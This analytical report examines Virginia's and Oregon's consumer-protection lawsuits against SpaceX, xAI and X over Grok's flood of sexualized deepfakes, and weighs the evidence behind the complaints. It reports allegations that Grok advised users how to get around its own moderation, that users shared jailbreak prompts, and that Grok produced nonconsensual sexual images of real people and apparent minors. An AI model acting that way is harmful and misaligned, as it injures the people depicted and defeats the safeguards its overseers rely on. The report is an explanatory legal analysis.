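The company published the document on 20 May, coincidentally the day after the federal removal duty took effect, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mega IPOs on the way* (2026). The public version was more specific about the product. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* reported that SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and its "Unhinged" voice mode, a combative personality setting, could expose it to regulatory and reputational risks. The warning could help the states, which accuse the company of promoting spicy mode without adequate safeguards, because it shows that by May SpaceX regarded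 the mode as a legal risk and still offered it. It does not show what xAI knew during the winter surge, and most of the images on X were made with the photo editor rather than spicy mode.

SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June in an offering that raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). From then on, it had to publish quarterly reports describing its legal proceedings.

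The first of these came out on 4 August. The company had set aside $354 million for lawsuits it expected to lose or settle. *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (MLex, 2026) quotes the company's description of these losses as ones "that are probable and reasonably estimable". The disputes the company described included sexual deepfakes made by Grok. They also included disputes over content moderation in Europe and the United States, a privacy case in California, and patent cases in Texas and elsewhere, according to *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026). The $354 million is therefore not an estimate of what Grok's images will cost.

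SpaceX held about $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), so even the whole reserve came to only about 0.7 percent of that. Fines on that scale would not force the company to change Grok, but a court order to redesign it or the loss of a large market would be harder to absorb.

### The October disclosure

The states' lawsuit "was no surprise to the company", Stanciuc wrote on 23 November, because SpaceX had told investors in an October securities filing that Virginia was considering legal action. Stanciuc paraphrases the filing, which is probably the quarterly report for July to September. That report has a section on legal proceedings and gives the number of SpaceX's shares as of 15 October. If this is the filing Stanciuc meant, SpaceX disclosed the threat in the second half of October, about three to six weeks before Virginia sued.

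SpaceX published the unwelcome warning because federal rules require a listed company to report important pending lawsuits, as well as proceedings it knows a government authority is contemplating. The obligation was new to SpaceX. If Virginia had sent the same warning in the spring, before the company listed its shares, outsiders might never have heard of it.

The paraphrase doesn't show how definite the warning was. A state "weighing" a lawsuit may have only asked the company for documents, or it may have finished a complaint and set a deadline. Virginia did investigate, since staff in Jones's office tested Grok's image moderation for the lawsuit. SpaceX could have learned of the state's plans from that investigation, from settlement talks, or from a formal notice.

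### Notice before a lawsuit

A formal notice is the most likely of these, because Virginia law normally requires one. Under the Code of Virginia, before suing under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act, the state's law against deceptive business practices, the attorney general must "give notice in writing that such proceedings are contemplated". The attorney general must also first give the company a reasonable opportunity to appear and either show that it did not break the law or sign an assurance of voluntary compliance, which is a written promise to obey the law from then on.

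The statute's wording fits what SpaceX reportedly told its investors. A company that received a letter saying that Virginia contemplated proceedings would have had to consider disclosing it, and "weighing legal action" is a natural paraphrase of such a letter. The timing also fits, since the law sets no number of days for a "reasonable opportunity" and a few weeks is plausible. This is still an inference, because no public document shows that the October warning was the notice the statute requires.

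Virginia could also have skipped the notice. The law allows this if the attorney general reasonably determines that waiting may cause irreparable harm, or believes that the company intends to leave the state, hide, or move its property away. Virginia had an obvious argument for irreparable harm, since it said Grok was generating sexual images of children. But it had first complained to xAI in January, so it would have been awkward to claim in the autumn that it couldn't wait for a notice period.

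A company can settle at this stage by signing an assurance of voluntary compliance. In Virginia, the assurance must be in writing and filed with a circuit court, and the parties can ask the court to approve it, according to the Code of Virginia's *Assurances of voluntary compliance*. An earlier text of the same section, *Assurances of voluntary compliance* (2017), adds that signing is not an admission of guilt for any purpose, though the attorney general can reopen the matter later. That protection would have appealed to SpaceX, because people suing it individually could not have cited the assurance as an admission of guilt.

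Oregon's procedure is similar but stricter about time. Before suing under the Unlawful Trade Practices Act, Oregon's consumer protection law, the state must ordinarily tell the company in writing which practice it considers unlawful and what it will ask a court to order. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes, the company then has 10 days to deliver a signed assurance. As in Virginia, there are exceptions.

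Oregon can reject an assurance the company signs if it doesn't promise restitution to people who lost money or property, or if it lacks provisions the state wants, such as record-keeping. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes, an accepted assurance goes to a court and then has the force of a judgment. Restitution on these terms would do little for most of the people in Grok's pictures, who lost their privacy and peace of mind but usually no money. They would still have had to bring their own lawsuits.

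Nobody has published an Oregon notice to SpaceX, and Stanciuc mentions a warning only from Virginia, but Oregon may still have given one. If it followed the ordinary procedure, it had to serve its notice by about 13 November, ten days before it sued, and a notice served in early November would have come too late for an October filing. Oregon also keeps these notices out of the public record for the first 10 days. That period would have ended by the time of the lawsuit, so if a notice exists, a public records request should turn it up. If none exists, Oregon must have relied on one of the exceptions.

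It is also unknown whether SpaceX offered either state an assurance, but it might have refused for good reason. In January the attorneys general had demanded that Grok be incapable of producing NCII, a standard it would probably have failed now and then. The letter set no penalty for failing, but a signed assurance with the same standard would have exposed SpaceX to fines. Oregon can seek a civil penalty for each wilful breach of an assurance, just as it can seek up to $25,000 for each wilful breach of an injunction, according to the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Civil penalties*. SpaceX could argue that an occasional failure of its filters was not wilful, but it would have to make that argument to a court each time, about a product that had generated millions of sexualized images in under two weeks. A narrower undertaking, such as switching off the editing of real people's photographs in both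 the app and X, would have been much safer to sign, but SpaceX would have had to give up a feature that Musk had personally advertised.

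## What do Virginia and Oregon allege, and under which laws?

Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok's owners told the public that X and Grok were safe but did not give them ordinary safeguards against sexual images of real people. Both states sued under consumer protection law rather than a law on sexual images. Both accuse the companies of deceiving consumers, and Oregon also accuses them of failing to disclose known risks and engaging in "unconscionable" practices. The states want court orders, penalties and the profits of the alleged wrongdoing, but neither has specified a total amount.

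### Two lawsuits and one law firm

Virginia sued in a state court in Richmond, and Oregon sued in Multnomah County Circuit Court in Portland. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists Oregon's four defendants: SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, which used to be xAI; X Corp., which runs the social network; and Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX). These appear to be the same four companies that the City of Baltimore sued in March, two of them under new names. Virginia's defendants also include SpaceX and X Corp. Accounts of the two suits do not list Musk as a defendant, although Virginia blames him for the strategy behind Grok.

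SpaceX is the richest defendant and the hardest to connect to the events of the winter, because it did not own Grok or X at the time. A parent company is not automatically liable for what a subsidiary did before the parent bought it. The states can still recover from the subsidiaries, and they allege that Grok can produce the same kind of images now that SpaceX owns it.

The cases are separate because an attorney general can ordinarily enforce only their own state's consumer law. States sometimes combine such claims, as Virginia and Oregon did in 2023 when they joined a large federal lawsuit against Meta, in which each state added claims under its own statute. The legal journalist Chris Geidner noted that both new suits rest on state law and are in state courts. That makes it harder for SpaceX to move them to federal court. Such a move normally requires a federal claim or a dispute between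 citizens of different states, and a state does not count as a citizen for that purpose. The cases also have different judges, so a defeat in Richmond would not end the case in Portland.

Both states hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, according to Stanciuc. This is probably why the two complaints are so alike.

### From a lagging chatbot to "zero tolerance"

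Virginia calls Grok a "lagging product" that its owners wanted to push to tens of millions of new users. Other AI companies worried that their chatbots could produce NCII and CSAM, but Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits", according to the complaint, as quoted by The Record. Virginia alleges that Musk led the decision to set Grok apart with sexual content.

This is the most serious factual claim in either lawsuit, but the states may not need to prove it. A false statement about safety can mislead consumers whatever the company's motive. Proof of motive would help show that the companies acted wilfully, which affects the penalties. The best evidence would be internal messages from 2025, which the states can now ask a court to make the companies hand over.

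Virginia alleges both that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and that they "declined to implement" them. These accusations differ because removing a working filter requires a decision, which often leaves a written record, while never building one may only be a sign of haste. Oregon alleges that the companies failed to deploy adequate protections, which is closer to the second accusation.

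Virginia's most specific evidence on this point is Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before anyone uses it. According to OPB, Virginia alleges that the published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage. They also placed few restrictions on sexual content. The point about vocabulary is true, since eighteen-year-olds are teenagers and many people call adult women girls, but the instruction is reckless for a product that makes sexual pictures. A system that cannot check anyone's age should treat those words as a reason to refuse, and wrongly refusing a few requests would have done xAI very little harm.

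Both states also cite xAI's marketing. Virginia says xAI presented Grok from the outset as a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and advertised its "rebellious streak". According to The Record, Virginia treats the second phrase as evidence that executives knew Grok could produce NCII and CSAM. That inference is weak, because "rebellious" could describe a chatbot that tells rude jokes, and xAI was using this language in 2023, well before Grok Imagine existed. Spicy mode is much better evidence, because xAI gave that name to a setting that produced nudity. Oregon alleges that the mode was part of a wider effort to distinguish Grok from its competitors and attract users.

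The two states may describe spicy mode differently. In Silverman's account of the Oregon complaint, the mode turns AI-generated pictures into sexualized video clips, while in Stanciuc's account of both suits, it works on photographs of real people. This matters because a company that limited the mode to invented people would have a reasonable answer to the charge that it was selling abuse.

Virginia also sees a profit motive in the January paywall, which it alleges did not stop people from generating nonconsensual images but "simply made that generation profitable".

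The legal claims depend most on the last part of the states' account, the companies' assurances. Both states cite X's declared policy of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and its January statements about its new restrictions. Oregon also cites xAI's rules against exploiting children. Jones said that X and xAI had falsely told consumers "time and again" that they were protected. Rayfield said the companies "lied to our faces about non-existent safety measures".

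Rayfield's version is too strong for the January measures, which had some effect, at least on X. The complaints are more careful. Oregon alleges that the measures did not fully solve the problem, and Virginia alleges that users could get around them through the app and the website. Virginia adds that users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which are worded to bypass a model's restrictions, and that the companies were slow to respond. Both states allege, in words quoted by The Record, that Grok "even advises users how to circumvent its own limited moderation measures". If the states can show that Grok did this regularly, it will be very hard for SpaceX to blame the users alone.

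The assurances differ in how useful they are to the states. "Zero tolerance" is easy to contradict, since Grok made images that the policy forbids, but it may not be a factual claim. A judge could read it as a description of how X treats offenders it catches. The January announcement is specific enough to be true or false, but it covered only the @Grok account on X, and the company will argue that it was accurate about that account. It also came after the worst of the surge, so it cannot have misled anyone who joined X or posted photographs before then. The most useful statement for the states would be a specific, false one made before Christmas 2025.

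The marketing also complicates the deception claim, because a company that advertises a spicy mode is hardly hiding that its product makes sexual pictures. Baltimore's suit cites a different kind of marketing. The city said xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The states can reconcile the spicy mode advertising with their deception claim only by arguing that the public knew Grok would make sexual images, but that the companies' rules and assurances led people to believe it would refuse to make them of children or of real people who had not agreed. On that reading, the advertising makes the assurances more important, because people needed them to feel safe using a network with such a tool attached.

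### The protections that Grok allegedly lacked

Oregon says Grok lacked several protections that the state calls industry standard. Silverman lists them as adequate red-teaming before release, filtering of prompts and outputs, independent third-party evaluation, and effective monitoring of the methods users develop to bypass restrictions.

In red-teaming, a company pays people to attack its own product and find out what it can be made to do. An obvious test of Grok's photo editor would have been to upload a picture of a clothed woman and ask it to remove her clothes, which would have taken a few minutes. Testing for CSAM is harder because a tester who succeeds has produced illegal material, so companies have to rely on indirect methods.

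A prompt filter checks the request before the model generates an image and refuses obvious violations. An output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it, which catches requests that seemed innocent, such as a coded phrase that users have found produces nudity. Neither filter can determine whether the person in a photograph has consented. But a request to edit a photograph includes the photograph, so a developer can refuse all sexual edits of photographs of people without identifying anyone. This rule would also block the few users who want sexual pictures of themselves.

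Independent evaluation means that outsiders with no stake in the launch date test the product. After release, the company monitors for new bypass methods, including those that users share publicly, and blocks them. Virginia's allegation about jailbreak prompts concerns this monitoring.

Virginia also sets a stricter standard than Oregon's list. It argues that most major AI developers designed their products so that they could not produce any sexualized images, in order to avoid producing nonconsensual ones. That is a sensible policy, but sexual pictures of invented adults are generally legal, and xAI was free to offer them. The states argue more convincingly that a company that offers sexual content needs better filters than its rivals, because its model will not refuse such requests by default.

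The parties are likely to argue at length over the word "adequate", because xAI had some restrictions on Grok and no statute or official standard sets out how much red-teaming an image generator needs. The states will have to prove what other companies did, probably through expert witnesses and the companies' published safety documents, and then show that xAI did substantially less. SpaceX's reply to the lawsuits describes screening of both prompts and outputs, so the parties may disagree more about when filters were introduced and how well they worked than about whether they exist now.

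A missing safeguard is also not deceptive by itself. Rayfield went further when speaking to reporters, calling Grok "intentionally designed to create sexualized images of nonconsenting adults and children", according to Focal News' *Oregon AG Dan Rayfield Sues SpaceX Over Grok AI's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). This local news site gives the wrong year for Grok's launch, so its report should be read with some care. The state does not have to prove that Grok was intentionally designed this way, only that the companies described or sold it in a way the law forbids.

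### Why states use consumer law against image abuse

Prosecuting image abuse one picture at a time would be impractical at Grok's scale. For each picture, a prosecutor would usually have to prove beyond reasonable doubt who was shown, that the person had not consented or was under 18, that the picture met the statute's definition, and which user had asked for it. Even a conviction would apply to only one user and would not change how Grok works.

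Like Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon avoid this by suing over what the companies told the public about safety. The images become evidence that the statements were false, and a few thousand well-documented examples can show that as well as a few million. Under the ordinary civil standard of proof, each state has to show that its case is more likely true than not.

The choice changes who the injured party is. *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Office of the Attorney General of Virginia, quotes Jones as saying the suit sought justice for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X" and whom the company had falsely assured that "their data and images would be safe". Many women in Grok's pictures belong to this group, because they had accounts and had posted the original photographs themselves. A woman who never used X, and whose photograph somebody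 else posted, is not included, even though she may have suffered more than anyone, because on this theory the companies made her no promise.

Most of the people the states describe as misled probably never used Grok. Oregon's complaint cites SpaceX filings that put the combined audience of X and Grok at about 550 million monthly users, of whom roughly 117 million had used Grok's AI features. Under the states' theory, the rest were misled too, because they used X believing that it kept sexual deepfakes out.

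Virginia must show that the companies supplied goods or services in "consumer transactions", although most people pay nothing to use X. The state faced a similar objection in its lawsuit against TikTok, which is also free. In 2025 the Richmond City Circuit Court rejected TikTok's demurrer, an argument that a lawsuit fails even if every fact it alleges is true, and let the case proceed on all counts under the same act. The court also held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the claims, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Virginia's *Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok's Request to Dismiss Case*. The ruling decided only that Virginia could try to prove its case, and it does not bind other judges, but it probably encouraged Virginia to sue SpaceX in the same city under the same law.

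### Deception, silence and "unconscionable" practices

The Virginia Consumer Protection Act (VCPA) forbids a long list of specific practices. For example, in its part of the 2023 suit against Meta, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Virginia Attorney General Targets Meta for Consumer Protection Violations*, Virginia relied on three items from the list. The first two forbid a company to misrepresent the characteristics or quality of what it supplies, and the third is a catch-all for any other deception or misrepresentation in a consumer transaction.

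The accusation against SpaceX follows this pattern. According to OPB, Virginia says the companies broke the act by falsely claiming that they had safeguards to keep harmful sexualized imagery away from consumers, and that they enforced them. Virginia's case therefore seems to rest on deception alone. The state discusses Grok's design at length, but the legal purpose is to show that the assurances were false. If X and xAI had never promised safety, Virginia would have a much weaker case against the same product. The catch-all might still cover a misleading silence, but that would be harder to argue than a false statement.

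Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA) gives Rayfield more grounds for claims. Against SpaceX, Oregon alleges misrepresentation, failure to disclose known risks, and practices it calls "unconscionable". Oregon also sued Meta in 2023 for misrepresenting the characteristics of its platforms, as *Oregon's Legal Battle with Meta Intensifies* (metaeatsbrains, 2023) recounts. It separately claimed that Meta had failed to disclose material defects, as *Oregon Pursues Legal Action Against Meta Over Alleged UTPA Violations* (legalpdf, 2024) describes.

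| | Virginia (VCPA) | Oregon (UTPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct alleged | Misrepresenting the safeguards on X and Grok | Misrepresenting safety features, failing to disclose known risks, unconscionable practices |
| State of mind for penalties | Wilful | Wilful, including cases where the company should have known |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $2,500 | $25,000 under the statute; the complaint names no amount |
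| Injunction | Sought | Sought, permanent |
| Disgorgement | Sought | Sought |
| Jury trial | No demand reported | Demanded |

Under the disclosure claim, Oregon would not have to argue that "zero tolerance" was a factual promise. It would need to show that Grok had a material defect, that the companies knew of it, and that they supplied the product without telling people. The companies' knowledge is easy to show for anyone who started using Grok after early January, when the problem was widely known. For earlier users, Oregon can point to the warning that consumer groups published in August 2025, although it was about a different tool from the one that flooded X with sexual deepfakes.

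It is less clear whether the problem was a "defect", and Oregon's slogan weakens its legal argument on this point. Rayfield says the lack of safety measures was "a feature, not a bug", but a defect is a bug almost by definition. Virginia makes the same point in its own words, but none of its claims depends on calling the product defective. Oregon's best answer is that a defect is judged from the consumer's point of view, so a car deliberately sold without working brakes is still defective to the person who buys it.

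Oregon's most ambitious claim is that the companies acted unconscionably. Oregon's law gives examples of such conduct, including knowingly taking advantage of a customer's ignorance and knowingly letting a customer enter a transaction that will bring them no real benefit. These were written with loans and hard selling in mind. The list is not exhaustive, but all of its examples involve a company exploiting its own customer, while the people Grok harmed were often targeted by someone else. Oregon could argue that the companies took advantage of X users who did not know that any photograph they posted could be turned into a sexual one. If the court accepts this, the claim will be more powerful than the others, because the companies could not fix the problem by rewording a policy. If it doesn't, Oregon still has the same deception case as Virginia.

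Both statutes reserve civil penalties for wilful violations. In Oregon, a violation can be wilful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unlawful. In Virginia, if the attorney general tells a company by certified mail that a practice violates the act and the company continues, a court can treat that as initial evidence of wilfulness, which the company then has to rebut. A pre-suit notice in October could have had this effect for anything the companies kept saying or doing in the weeks that followed. The January letter is less useful for this purpose because the attorneys general wrote that Grok's output might break the law but did not accuse xAI of violating Virginia's act in particular.

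### What counts as one violation?

Blair and Lewis (2026) report in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* that Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend largely on what the court counts as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|
| Each false statement | 10, for illustration | $25,000 |
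| Each misled account holder | 100,000 | $250 million |
| Each misled account holder | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

Virginia has not publicly chosen among these ways of counting violations. It asked for $2,500 for each "willful violation" and said it would prove the exact number at trial, according to OPB. Jones's remark about "millions of Virginians" suggests that the state would like to count account holders. Two million of them would bring the maximum penalty to $5 billion. But he made that remark to the press, and it does not commit the state to any way of counting.

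SpaceX will presumably argue that violations should be counted by statement. The act punishes practices, it can say, so a company that publishes one policy on one web page has committed one violation, however many people could have read it. But this would make the penalty trivial. A company that misled a whole state would owe less than the price of a used car, and Virginia would spend far more bringing the case than it could win in penalties.

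Virginia has a decent argument for counting one violation per account holder, because the act forbids deception in connection with a consumer transaction and each account holder has a separate relationship with X. The argument is weaker on whether each of them was misled. Hardly anyone reads a social network's policy on child exploitation before signing up, and many Virginians opened their accounts years before Grok existed. To count every account as a violation, a judge would have to assume that the statements reached all of these people or hold that it doesn't matter whether they did.

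A court might prefer something between the two, such as the number of Virginians who bought a subscription after a particular false statement. The company has records of the date and price of each purchase. That count would be far smaller than the number of accounts but much larger than ten.

Virginia would find it harder to justify counting images. It avoided having to prove each image because it sued over what the companies said, so it can't easily seek a penalty for each one. It might try to count each time a consumer in Virginia came across an image, but nobody outside the company could work out that number.

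A judge could also set the penalty below the maximum. One who accepted a million violations but thought $2.5 billion excessive could set it at $25 each, for a total of $25 million. So even if Virginia won completely on how to count violations, we would not know what SpaceX would pay. The $354 million that SpaceX set aside in August for all its probable lawsuit losses would cover the middle figure in the table but not the last one. SpaceX could still pay the last one, which is about 5 percent of the cash it held at the end of September.

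Oregon's limit is ten times as high, so only 100,000 violations there would add up to $2.5 billion. Focal News reports that, according to the lawsuit, hundreds of thousands of Oregonians have X accounts. Oregon says it will request an amount at trial, and in its complaint it values the whole claim at more than $1 million. That figure is probably a formality rather than an estimate, because Oregon's courts base filing fees on the size of a claim.

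### The January demands and the relief sought

The lawsuits can produce an enforceable order, which the January letter could not. But the relief the states reportedly want roughly matches only the first of the letter's four demands, an end to Grok's ability to make these images.

Virginia asked the court to stop the companies from further violating consumer protection law. Read narrowly, such an order would only require them to stop deceiving people. They could comply by withdrawing their assurances, or by telling users plainly that Grok may turn their photographs into sexual images. That result would be absurd, and few companies would publish such a warning, but it follows from a legal theory that treats the false statement as the wrong. To get Grok itself changed, Virginia will probably have to persuade the judge that the companies should make their assurances true.

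Oregon is better placed to ask for a new design. If its court finds it unconscionable to offer the photo editor without adequate filters, the court would naturally order that the filters be added or the editor switched off. The protections on Oregon's list would be a reasonable starting point for such an order, and a judge could enforce them more easily than the standard in the January letter. A judge can check whether a company has hired outside evaluators, but no one can guarantee that an image generator will never produce a forbidden picture.

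An injunction would also give legal force to the January request for safeguards that are "effective, durable, and consistently enforced", as the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland put it in *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. xAI could loosen its voluntary restrictions at any time, but loosening court-ordered restrictions would expose it to further penalties.

The reported requests do not mention deleting old images. The states may have left this out because the Take It Down Act now covers removal, though only of images that victims report. The states also ask for nothing against individual users, who are not defendants. They have little reason to focus on users' guilt, since they blame the companies' design and SpaceX already emphasizes what users did.

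The reported relief also no longer includes user control, which is a pity, because that was the easiest demand to write into an order. A judge could require X to turn off the editing of other people's photographs by default. Either state could still propose this if it wins, since both say they want new protections for consumers and Oregon asked for "other relief" beyond the items it listed.

The lawsuits add demands for money. Besides penalties and legal costs, both states want disgorgement, which does not require anyone to show a personal loss. This suits a case in which most of the misled consumers paid nothing and could not claim a refund. It also makes Virginia's complaint about the paywall more useful, because subscriptions are the only way a user's wish to make these images might have directly produced revenue. The states would still have to separate people who subscribed for that reason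 from those who wanted a verified account, fewer advertisements or help with homework, and X never asked customers why they subscribed.

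## How strong is the evidence behind the complaints?

The evidence that Grok posted millions of sexualized images on X is strong because two separate analyses reached compatible results. Some clearly appeared to show children, but estimates of how many vary widely. The states also cite a steep rise in reports of suspected child exploitation, which could reflect more abuse, better detection or a change in paperwork. None of these figures shows what Grok's owners intended.

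Both lawsuits draw heavily on journalists' investigations, according to OPB. That is normal for a complaint, which only has to set out what the state expects to prove. At trial, courts do not usually accept a newspaper article as proof of the facts in it. The states will need testimony from the researchers or from experts who can repeat the work, or the companies' own records.

### Three million sexualized images

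The main figure in both lawsuits comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok publicly posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH sorted the sample using AI and manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It classed 12,995 of the images, or about 65 percent, as sexualized. CCDH applied that share to the full set and estimated that 3,002,712 images were sexualized, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

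The sample is easily large enough, though the last few digits of the estimate aren't reliable. Sampling error depends mainly on how many images the researchers examine and hardly at all on how many exist. For a share of 65 percent in a random sample of 20,000, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, which puts the total between roughly 2.97 and 3.03 million.

Misclassification is a bigger source of error. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on an AI news site, gives the classifier an F1 score of 95 percent. This score combines the share of images labeled as sexualized that really are with the share of all sexualized images that the software finds. If the software wrongly included about as many images as it missed, the total would still be about right. If all its mistakes went in one direction and manual review corrected none of them, the true figure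 could be as low as 2.7 million or as high as 3.3 million, but either would support the states' case just as well.

SpaceX may prefer to attack CCDH itself, a campaigning group that Musk sued in 2023 for collecting data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed that lawsuit, though an appeal was pending in January. But Conger and colleagues at the New York Times made their own count by running two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether the images were sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. Their estimate of at least 41 percent is lower than CCDH's mostly because it covers only women and they chose to be conservative.

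A third analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) by the research group AI Forensics, is the one the attorneys general cited in their January letter. It covers an earlier period, mostly before the surge. AI Forensics found that 53 percent of the images contained people in minimal attire, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

| Analysis | Images examined | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
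|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

Some estimates are higher. TechSpot reported a calculation by the researcher Genevieve Oh that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. The percentages depend heavily on how "sexualized" is defined and the dates covered, so a court should not average them. The Times figure is the safest minimum for X.

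Some reports also get the study period wrong. The Record writes that Grok posted the three million images in eight days, but 29 December to 8 January is eleven. The rates in Oregon's complaint, which Silverman quotes, confirm the longer period. They are 190 sexualized images per minute and one that appeared to show a child about every 41 seconds. Over eight days, the same totals would be about 260 per minute and one every 30 seconds. Even the correct rates are averages over a very uneven period, since Grok posted nearly all of the images after Musk's posts on 31 December.

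### How many showed real people?

Because CCDH counted swimwear and underwear as sexualized, its total is hard to compare with figures for other sites. Conger and colleagues point out that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. By CCDH's count, Grok produced about seventy times as many sexualized pictures, but many of them were much milder, and counts of pictures and videos are not directly comparable.

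None of these analyses gives the share of sexualized images that showed real people, which is a more important gap for the lawsuits. An image generator can also draw people who don't exist. The share showing real people was probably large, though, since the women the Times found in the results included influencers, musicians, actresses and people who seemed to be ordinary users of X.

The companies' records could help narrow down how many images show real people who did not consent. An edited image starts from a photograph, so the system should have a record of which images were edits and which it generated from a written request alone. Consent is harder to establish. The person pictured may well have agreed if the same account posted the photograph and requested the edit, but probably did not if the request came from a stranger. These rules are imperfect, because people post pictures of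 their friends and former partners, but a sample sorted this way would be much more useful to a judge than a figure that includes generated images of fictional people in swimwear.

The states can make their deception claims without this number, since a set of well-documented cases could be enough. They need it more to argue about the scale of the harm or to claim that most of what Grok produced was abuse.

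### Images that appeared to show children

CCDH found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, or 0.5 percent of its sample. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, which gives the estimate of roughly 23,000 that both states cite. This estimate is much less precise than the overall figure. A small count from a random sample typically varies by about its square root, here about 10. Doubling that gives a 95 percent margin of about 20 images, or a fifth, either way, so the estimate ranges from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

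This range covers only random sampling error. Researchers also have to judge the ages of people in generated images by how they look. If reviewers had decided that 20 of the 101 images showed young adults, the estimate would have fallen by about 4,600. Software errors matter more when the images being sought are rare. Wrongly flagging half a percent of a 20,000-image sample would produce 100 false results, about as many as CCDH found altogether. Manual review can remove these false results, but it can't find the images of children that the software missed unless reviewers look at the whole sample.

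AI Forensics' work suggests a lower figure. Using Google's Gemini model, it estimated that 2 percent of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, a group that includes some adults. It reported that researchers then checked those images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is about 0.15 percent of the sample. At the same rate, Grok would have posted about 7,000 such images during CCDH's study period.

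The two results don't necessarily conflict. AI Forensics looked mainly at the week before the surge, and its 30 images don't include boys or children whom Grok showed fully dressed in sexual poses. But the gap is far wider than the sampling error in CCDH's figure, so 23,000 shouldn't be treated as settled. The evidence supports little more than "thousands, and quite possibly more than 20,000". Both figures count images, and several could show the same child.

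CCDH's figure is also not a count of CSAM images, because a picture of a child in swimwear can meet CCDH's definition without meeting a criminal one. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) has firmer evidence of criminal imagery, although it concerns far fewer images. The foundation, a British organisation whose analysts assess such material, found imagery of girls aged between 11 and 13 that it considered criminal under UK law. Users of a dark web forum had boasted of making it with Grok Imagine. The analysts confirmed what the images were, but said only that they appeared to come from the tool, so the states will want technical evidence linking particular files to Grok. An American court will also have to assess the images under American law.

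### Images that stayed online

Oregon says that nearly 30 percent of the images of children CCDH identified were still public a week or more later. The percentage comes from CCDH's check on 15 January, when 29 of the 101 images were still up, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. With so few images, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the true share of such images that stayed up was probably between 20 and 38 percent.

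Accounts differ on when the week began. The Record writes that the images remained up a week or more "after they were flagged", which suggests that someone had reported them to X. Silverman writes "identified" instead. The dates suggest that the week ran from the end of the study period on 8 January, exactly a week before the check. Every image had therefore been public for at least a week, whether or not CCDH had told X about it.

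The difference matters because leaving up a picture of a child after a specific complaint is worse than failing to find it. But even the interpretation most favorable to X reflects poorly on the company, because it had known about the problem since at least 3 January and its own chatbot's account had posted all of the images. The Record adds that many images remained available at separate web addresses after X removed them. A social network can delete a post but leave the image file on its servers, where anyone with the direct link can still open it.

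On the other hand, about 70 percent of the images were no longer public in posts by 15 January, so the problem was incomplete removal rather than no removal. The figures don't show whether X removed the images or users deleted them.

### The CyberTipline reports

Oregon's other large numbers come from the CyberTipline, the US system through which companies report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Federal law requires companies that become aware of suspected CSAM, among other things, to report it. Silverman gives two sets of figures from the complaint that measure different things.

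The first covers only xAI, which submitted more than 135,000 reports in 2025. Fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) explains why. NCMEC had told the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, that more than 90 percent of xAI's reports originally contained too little information about the user. A report can describe a serious crime and still be useless to the police if it doesn't help them find anyone. The figure therefore shows that xAI reported badly, not that the other 90 percent were false alarms.

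The word "initially" also matters because xAI later resubmitted the reports with more information. According to the committee, NCMEC met xAI's staff and was then "forced to escalate the situation to X Corp." before the company fixed the problem. In a letter to Grassley, xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas wrote that the company "promptly arranged a live meeting" after receiving feedback in late 2025, but did not mention the escalation (Fernández, 2026). By 10 January, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users.

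NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* supports parts of both accounts. It lists xAI among twelve companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence occurred, but notes a significant improvement in early 2026.

The second set combines reports submitted by xAI and X Corp., which rose 88 percent, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon cites this increase as evidence that Grok's safeguards were inadequate. That is a reasonable suspicion, since the increase coincided with the surge in images, but there are several other possible explanations.

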